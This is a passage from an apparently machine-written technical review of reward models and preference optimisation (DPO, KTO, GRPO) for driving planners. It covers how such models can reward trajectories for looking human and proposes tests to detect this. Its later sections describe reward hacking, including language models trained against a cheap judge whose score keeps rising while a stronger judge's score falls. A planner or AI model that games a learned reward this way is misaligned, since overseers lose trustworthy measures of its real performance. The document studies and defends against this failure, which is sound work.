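| Five times, maximum over paths | 7.965 |
| Two times, weighted sum with $\eta = 1$ | 8.147 |
| Five times, weighted sum with $\eta = 1$ | 8.130 |
| Five times, weighted sum with $\eta = 0.3$ | 8.211 |
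| Five times, equal weights | 7.834 |

The weighted sum accounts for most of the gain. Checking more waypoints made almost no difference, but the test could hardly have detected a benefit because the standard score ignores the added waypoints. The team selected each run's best checkpoint on the held-out sequences, which somewhat inflates all the scores. With so few sequences, the order of the three best versions could easily be due to chance.

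The weighted sum may also open a new loophole, because a plan can earn credit from several paths at once. Suppose the paths rated 9 and 7 are 2.4 m apart and pass on either side of a traffic cone. Each box at 5 seconds extends up to 1.8 m sideways, so a plan straight through the cone lies inside both. It scores 6.9 at that moment, compared with 5.8 for the best-rated path. Under the original maximum, both would score 9. This example follows from the formula, and the experiments did not test such cases.

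### Rules for feasibility and safety

Rules can also limit the damage from a learned reward. The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation, but a Bradley-Terry reward has no upper limit, so a large enough source bonus could outweigh any fixed penalty. A developer can avoid this by mapping the learned reward into the range from 0 to 1, for example with the logistic function, and then subtracting 1 for a collision. Every trajectory without a collision then ranks above every trajectory with one.

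Feasibility rules are easier to apply than collision rules because checking limits on curvature, acceleration and jerk requires only the trajectory and the car's properties. *FeaXDrive*'s curvature term more than halved the violations that remained after reinforcement learning.

Rules mostly improve what they measure. The *MAGNIFIED* team used two, and varied how the reward divided its weight between overlapping other road users and leaving the road:

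| Weight on leaving the road | Scenarios with an overlap | Scenarios off the road |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 10.10% | 5.60% |
| 0 | 8.76% | 5.88% |
| 0.25 | 8.60% | 3.68% |
| 1 | 10.06% | 3.57% |

Training on overlaps alone made the planner leave the road slightly more often, and training on road departures alone hardly reduced overlaps. By the same logic, adding a collision rule to a biased reward model would stop the collisions the rule detects, but the model would still be biased in scoring the trajectories that pass.

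### Whether direct preference optimisation avoids the problem

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,\tau) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} + c(x)$$

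The constant $c(x)$ is the same for both trajectories of a pair and cancels. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l)}\right)$$

The planner therefore contains an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely training has made a trajectory. This reward can learn a source cue from mixed pairs just as a separate network can. If human trajectories win 80% of the pairs and quality doesn't predict the winner, the loss is lowest when their implicit reward is 1.39 higher, as before. With $\beta = 0.1$, the planner reaches that gap by making human trajectories about a million times ($e^{13.9}$) as likely relative to generated ones as they were originally. A real planner would not get that far, but the loss pushes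 it in that direction.

Mixed pairs harm DPO training even if the planner recognises the source perfectly. A bonus that every sample shares cancels out in GRPO, but in DPO the recording is one side of the pair, so the loss pushes down the planner's own samples whenever they lose, including the ones that drive well. Tian and Goel make this criticism of earlier methods that treat every generated sample as bad, and the near-chance ranking accuracy in their mixed-pair experiment, which used a closely related loss, supports it.

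If both trajectories in a pair come from the planner, the source term cancels in the implicit reward too. Smoothness can still affect the result if the labels favour smooth samples, but training on these pairs no longer rewards a trajectory for being human.

#### Choosing human-like trajectories as losers

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, draw both trajectories from the planner, which assigns a probability to each of 8,192 vocabulary trajectories. They first train it towards a target that combines safety with closeness to the human trajectory:

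$$p(\tau) \propto e^{-0.1\,d(\tau)} \times \text{PDMS}(\tau)$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the recorded human trajectory. A candidate 5 m further away counts 0.61 times as much, and one with a PDMS of 0 gets no weight, however close it is to the human trajectory. This preference for human driving has a known size, unlike a bonus hidden in a reward model, and cannot outweigh a collision. The resulting planner had a PDMS of 88.8, compared with 87.2 when the target used only the rules and 82.5 when it used only the human trajectory. The version trained only on rules made more progress but had more collisions.

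The team then applies DPO. For each scene it draws 1,024 candidates from the planner and takes the one with the highest target value as the winner. The choice of loser made a clear difference:

| Loser in each pair | PDMS |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 88.8 |
| Candidate with the lowest target value | 89.3 |
| Unsafe candidate closest to the winner | 89.7 |
| Unsafe candidate closest to the human trajectory | 90.0 |

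A candidate is "unsafe" if its PDMS is below 0.3. When the loser is the worst candidate, it will often be both unsafe and far from the human trajectory, so closeness alone can predict the winner. Using an unsafe loser that is close to the human trajectory makes that shortcut unreliable, much as shifted recordings do for a reward model.

PDMS was used both to label the training data and to measure the result, so the improvement could reflect errors in PDMS itself. In closed loop on Bench2Drive, the finished planner had a higher driving score than the four planners it was compared with (62.0, against 59.9 for the next best), but its comfort score of 26.8 was well below the highest, 46.0. Shang and colleagues kept a KL penalty and the first-stage loss during DPO, so the results do not show the effect of DPO alone.

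#### Letting a vision-language model choose

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) gets its labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model. The planner produces 12 trajectories for a scene. Gemini receives camera images, an overhead picture of each trajectory, the car's speed and the route, and picks the best trajectory. That trajectory is then paired with each of the other 11.

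The team tested the planner on WOD-E2E scenes that people had rated, which makes this a more independent test than *DriveDPO*'s. Some versions also imitated the top-rated trajectory in each training scene:

| Training | RFS | Average distance from the top-rated trajectory (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| DPO on its own samples | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation, and DPO on the rated trajectories | 8.01 | 2.67 |
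| Imitation, and DPO on its own samples | 8.16 | 2.88 |

DPO alone raised RFS slightly but moved the planner 22% further from the top-rated trajectory. This may be because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the winning and losing trajectories. If the winner becomes half as likely and the loser a hundredth as likely, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.52 with $\beta = 0.1$. The lost probability moves to other trajectories, including some that nobody compared. Imitation counters this by directly raising the probability of one good trajectory.

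With imitation, pairs of the planner's own samples gave a higher RFS than pairs of human-rated trajectories, but also a larger average distance. The researchers attribute the higher RFS to the number of comparisons, 11 per scene instead of 3. The planner's own samples may also help because they contain the mistakes it actually makes. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it changes the labeller, the number of pairs and the source of the trajectories together.

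#### Comparing only trajectories close to the human one

*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* extends the idea of comparing similar trajectories. Its planner adjusts 256 vocabulary trajectories to the scene, and only the 64 closest to the human trajectory can become preference examples. An evaluator then gives each a reward, mostly from the logarithms of the NAVSIM rule scores. Trajectories with rewards above −0.6 count as good, and those with rewards below −1.0 count as bad. The reference level $z_0$ is the average implicit reward of the trajectories in between.

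The method uses Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which doesn't need paired examples. KTO raises the implicit reward of good examples above $z_0$ and lowers that of bad examples below it. The planner generates both kinds of example. If the good ones were recordings instead, KTO would learn cues that distinguish recorded from generated trajectories. The filter keeps both good and bad examples close to the human path, so the planner can't succeed merely by avoiding paths far from it.

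This approach has a drawback similar to TrajHF's. If the recorded driver waited behind a parked van, a safe pass around it may fall outside the closest quarter and never count as a good example. A second loss on the rewards of all 256 candidates partly makes up for this, because it can still give such a pass a high score.

Training the planner with KTO and this second loss raised PDMS from 88.3 to 89.6. With KTO and the original loss on the separate rule scores, PDMS reached 89.0. Both versions use the filter that restricts preferences to the closest quarter, so the comparison shows the benefit of the second loss but not how much of the gain comes from the filter.

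## How to test whether a reward model judges driving or source

After normalising the trajectories, widening the training data and limiting the planner, a developer still doesn't know whether the reward model relies on source cues. Five tests can help them find out. Four need only the reward model and some trajectories, and one runs while the planner trains. Driving researchers have published results for some of this testing. The rest comes from work on language models and animal movement, or follows from the formulas in earlier sections.

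### Classifying trajectories by shape alone

One test is to train a classifier to tell human trajectories from generated ones, using equal numbers of each from the same scenes, with all information about the scene removed. The classifier is then tested on drives it has not seen, before and after normalisation. A convenient measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random human trajectory as more human than a random generated one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

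The classifier should receive speeds and accelerations as well as positions. *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting* (2026) compares real and simulated flies over 64 frames. For its reference model, a classifier that used position and pose was right as little as 65% of the time, while one that used velocity did substantially better. The researchers also trained a classifier to separate two halves of the real data, and it scored about 50%, as expected by chance. A driving team needs the same control, because a human-against-human score well above 50% means the classifier is detecting something other than source.

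A high AUC can also reflect real differences in behaviour. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a classifier separated generated traffic scenes from recorded ones with an AUC of 0.993, but the generator drew vehicle densities, speeds and routes at random, so the traffic itself differed. Collisions in a planner's trajectories can raise the AUC in the same way. The team should therefore repeat the test on human and generated trajectories that have equal rule scores and end within a metre or so of each other. If the AUC on these trajectories is still close to 1 after normalisation, the normalisation has left source cues in place.

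This test misses cues that depend on the scene, such as how far people steer away from parked cars. It also can't show whether the reward model uses a cue, only that the cue is available. The classifier's log-odds can help check for use, because they approximate $\ln(d_H/d_G)$, the reward that a pure source detector would learn. Among planner samples with equal rule scores in the same scene, the log-odds should correlate only weakly with the reward, so a strong positive correlation is a warning that the reward model may be judging source.

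### Comparing accuracy with the always-human rule

On any set of mixed pairs, the team should compare the reward model's accuracy with that of the rule "always prefer the human trajectory". A model fails if it does not clearly beat the rule. Song and colleagues' judge failed on the DriveCritic test pairs, where its accuracy was 76.0% and the rule's was 78.2%.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, present a judge that combines a vision-language model with fixed driving rules. They tested it on 862 of the DriveCritic pairs, after discarding 304 that they considered ambiguous:

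| Method | Agreement with human preference |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 56.5% |
| Closest to the human trajectory | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic's model | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge, 2 billion parameters | 80.6% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 82.8% |

The second row is equivalent to the always-human rule because the human trajectory is at distance zero from itself. DriveJudge beats it by 12 points, which looks like a clear pass.

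However, the counts suggest a problem with the filter, which seems to have removed every progress-only pair that the human trajectory won and nothing else. The original test set has exactly 304 such pairs. The always-human rule matches 912 of the original 1,166 labels and 608 of the remaining 862, so the human trajectory must have won all 304 discarded pairs, assuming the other labels stayed the same. The EPDMS results fit this explanation, because EPDMS always prefers the faster trajectory in progress-only pairs and lost almost no matches when the 304 pairs were removed. It matched about 483 labels before filtering and 487 after.

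If this is right, the human trajectory loses every remaining progress-only pair. A rule that picks the human trajectory when lane keeping differs, and the faster one otherwise, would then match 807 of 862 labels, or 93.6%, without looking at the scene. The filtered set would also contain no progress-only pair in which the slower trajectory was the better choice. Teams should therefore compare their model with both the plain rule and rules that combine source with one obvious feature.

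Beating these rules shows that the model uses some other information. It can still add a bonus for human trajectories on top.

### Accuracy when the generated trajectory is better

To find such a bonus, the team should report accuracy separately for the pairs in which the generated trajectory won. In DriveCritic's test set, the vocabulary trajectory won 254 pairs, 55 of them lane-against-progress and 199 progress-only. An overall accuracy of 76.0% means about 886 correct answers. The model could have reached that total either by getting 97% of the human-won pairs right and none of the others, or by getting 69% of the human-won pairs right and all of the others.

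The average of the two accuracies is a better summary measure, because a rule that always picks the human trajectory scores 50% on it. A bad result is high accuracy when the human trajectory wins and accuracy below 50% when it loses. The 55 lane-against-progress pairs are too few for a precise answer, since chance could move the result by about 13 points in either direction. Chen and colleagues could split their DriveReward benchmark by source without new labels.

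If raters score both trajectories, the team can also estimate the size of the model's bonus for looking human. It sorts the pairs by how much higher the raters scored the generated trajectory, then finds the margin at which the model's accuracy passes 50%. If that margin is 1.5 rating points, the bonus is equivalent to about 1.5 points. Without a bonus, accuracy should be above 50% at any margin above zero.

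Language-model researchers look for similar conflicts in existing data. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set from a large collection of human preferences by selecting pairs in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. A driving team could select pairs in which raters rejected the smoother trajectory.

The labels are the weak point of such a test. If raters favour paths that look human, a reward model with the same bias can still score well. Raters should therefore see both trajectories drawn in the same way, without knowing the source. DriveCritic's test labels come from one annotator, so how often a second annotator would disagree is unknown.

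Song and colleagues also tested their model by swapping the order of the trajectories, which changed 18% of its verdicts. This test can't rule out that a model is judging source, because one that recognised the source perfectly would give the same verdict in either order.

### Changing the noise but not the manoeuvre

The tests so far compare trajectories that differ in many ways at once. A more direct test is to change only the fine detail of a trajectory and see whether its reward changes. The team adds independent noise of, say, 1, 2, 5 and 10 cm to the waypoints, or smooths them lightly, and scores each version with the reward model in the same scene. Near a kerb, a few centimetres can turn a pass into a violation, so the team also runs each version through the simulated controller and discards it if any rule score has changed.

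The shifted recordings of Li and colleagues provide a reference for judging the size of a change in reward. For a driver who left 1 m of clearance, their formula gives a near miss with 30 cm of clearance and three violations that go 15, 35 and 60 cm over the road edge. The reward should drop sharply between the near miss and the 15 cm violation, and hardly change with jitter that the controller removes. If 5 cm of such jitter lowers the reward as much as driving 15 cm off the road, the model is unfit for training a planner.

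Added noise may not resemble the planner's own errors, so a swap is more realistic. Fit a smooth curve to each trajectory of a mixed pair and call what is left over the residual. Then put the human residual on the generated curve and the generated residual on the human curve. With invented rewards, the result might look like this:

| | Human residual | Generated residual |
|---|---|---|
| Human curve | 3.0 | 1.8 |
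| Generated curve | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The original human trajectory scores 3.0 and the original generated one scores 2.2. But when both have the same residual, the generated manoeuvre scores 0.4 higher, whichever residual is used. The human trajectory scores higher in the original comparison only because its residual adds 1.2 more than the generated one. The swap works best on gentle driving, because a smooth curve cannot follow a sharp swerve and part of the manoeuvre would end up in the residual.

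I know of no driving study that has tried this swap. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies a similar method to language models, comparing the reward model's preferences with people's on pairs of answers written to differ in one superficial feature. These preferences conflicted in 39.4% of the evaluations.

Perturbations test only the features that the team thinks to change. A reward model could be unaffected by jitter and still give common manoeuvres higher scores, and a planner in training will produce combinations of features that nobody has listed.

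### Tracking an independent judge during training

The team therefore also needs to watch how the planner behaves as it trains on the reward. The clearest protocol for this comes from research on language models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to answer medical and science questions, with a cheap language model as the judge that graded each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the model in training answered a separate set of questions, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company graded its answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, too much to use at every step.

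On the medical questions, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, because one judge may be stricter. A constant bias shifts a curve up or down but cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. The one exception they acknowledge is a stronger judge whose errors change as the model changes. They also track the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. In driving, the equivalent would be the share of trajectories that the reward model rates highly and the independent judge rejects.

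Source cues may not produce such a clear signal. A planner that only learns to look human can gain reward while its driving stays the same, so the independent score would stay flat instead of falling. But the score could also be flat because it has reached its ceiling. I would add a third curve showing the average log-odds from the shape classifier, which is frozen before planner training starts. If the reward and the log-odds rise together while the independent score stays flat, the added reward probably comes from source cues.

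*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest driving experiment. They trained DiffusionDrive on scenes from three cities and then tried to improve it in rounds. A learned critic predicted the PDMS of 20 proposals per scene, and the highest-scoring proposal became the new training target. They used a hidden judge to compute the actual PDMS on 16,685 frames from Boston, a city excluded from all training. When they trained the critic on its own labels and used its predictions to decide which planners to keep, they kept three, all of which scored worse in Boston than the planners they replaced.

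In the first round, the critic's reported gain was 0.095 higher than the gain in Boston. About 0.070 of that difference came from the critic's errors on its own frames, and the rest from gains that did not carry over to Boston. In a separate set of runs, even the true PDMS on familiar frames would have approved 8 of 15 planners that did worse on new frames. Even an accurate independent judge therefore has to score new scenes. But the hidden judge here was PDMS, with its blind spots, and the planner imitated selected proposals instead of training with GRPO.

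With a check after every few updates, one noisy result will eventually look good by luck. Huang and colleagues use a statistical test that stays valid however often they check the results. On pairs of planners with a known difference, it accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 losses.

The evaluation should report closed-loop results alongside these scores, since Zhu and colleagues found that a planner's open-loop score can rise while its driving gets worse. Human raters should compare the current planner with the original without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a 55% preference would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. At ten seconds per comparison, one person could finish in about 67 minutes.

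Huang and colleagues also ran blind comparisons on a real van. They drove the imitation-trained and reinforced versions of ReCogDrive back to back in random order, and the safety driver did not know which was which. On a route with a left curve, the reinforced version got further in all six pairs, by 10.4 m on average. Neither version ever completed the curve, which shows that a relative test can confirm an improvement in a planner that still cannot complete the route's curve.

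### Whether a vision-language judge is free of source cues

A vision-language model is a tempting independent judge because it can score new scenes without human raters. DriveJudge limits what that model decides. It looks at camera images and an overhead map and says which of seven driving rules are relevant in the scene. Fixed functions then compute the score:

$$S = \prod_{m \in P}\big(g_m s_m + 1 - g_m\big) \times \frac{\sum_{m \in A} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in A} g_m w_m}$$

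Here $s_m$ is the score on rule $m$, $w_m$ is its weight, and $g_m$ is 1 if the model marks the rule as relevant and 0 if not. $P$ contains the rules on collisions, drivable area and driving direction, and $A$ contains the other four. When a car has to use the opposite lane to get past a construction site, the model can set $g_m$ to 0 for the driving-direction rule. In one such case, EPDMS penalised the car heavily, while DriveJudge gave it a score of 1.00.

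The fixed functions don't respond to most source cues, but the model's choice of which rules to switch off might. Its prompt includes a drawing of the trajectory, so it could learn to switch off lane rules for paths that look human. Its training would encourage this. Sun and colleagues first taught it which rules to switch off using only human driving, then rewarded it for matching the DriveCritic labels, which favour the human trajectory in every training pair that sets lane keeping against progress. The second stage raised the smaller model's agreement from 58.8% to 80.6%. A simple precaution would be to choose the rules once per scene, with no trajectory drawn, and apply them to every candidate.

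Another of their tests gives better evidence that DriveJudge assesses the driving itself. Annotators judged whether 1,083 two-second windows of human driving were reasonable, and DriveJudge separated the reasonable windows from the unreasonable ones with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for EPDMS. People drove every window, so recognising the source could not help DriveJudge tell them apart. Sun and colleagues have not tested DriveJudge in closed loop or as a reward. A planner trained on it might find paths that make it switch off a rule that would penalise them, so I would never let it switch off the collision rule.

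Judges that score directly have fewer safeguards. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that language reward models slightly prefer text from the model they were built on. The same could happen in driving if the judge and the planner share a base model, so they should come from different families. A larger model may not be a better judge. In robot manipulation, Huang and colleagues ran their acceptance test on verdicts from five off-the-shelf judges. The best of them matched the decisions based on actual task success in 27 of 38 rounds, compared with 35 for the small classifier trained inside the loop. Before relying on any such judge, a team should run the same noise and residual-swap tests on it as on the reward model.
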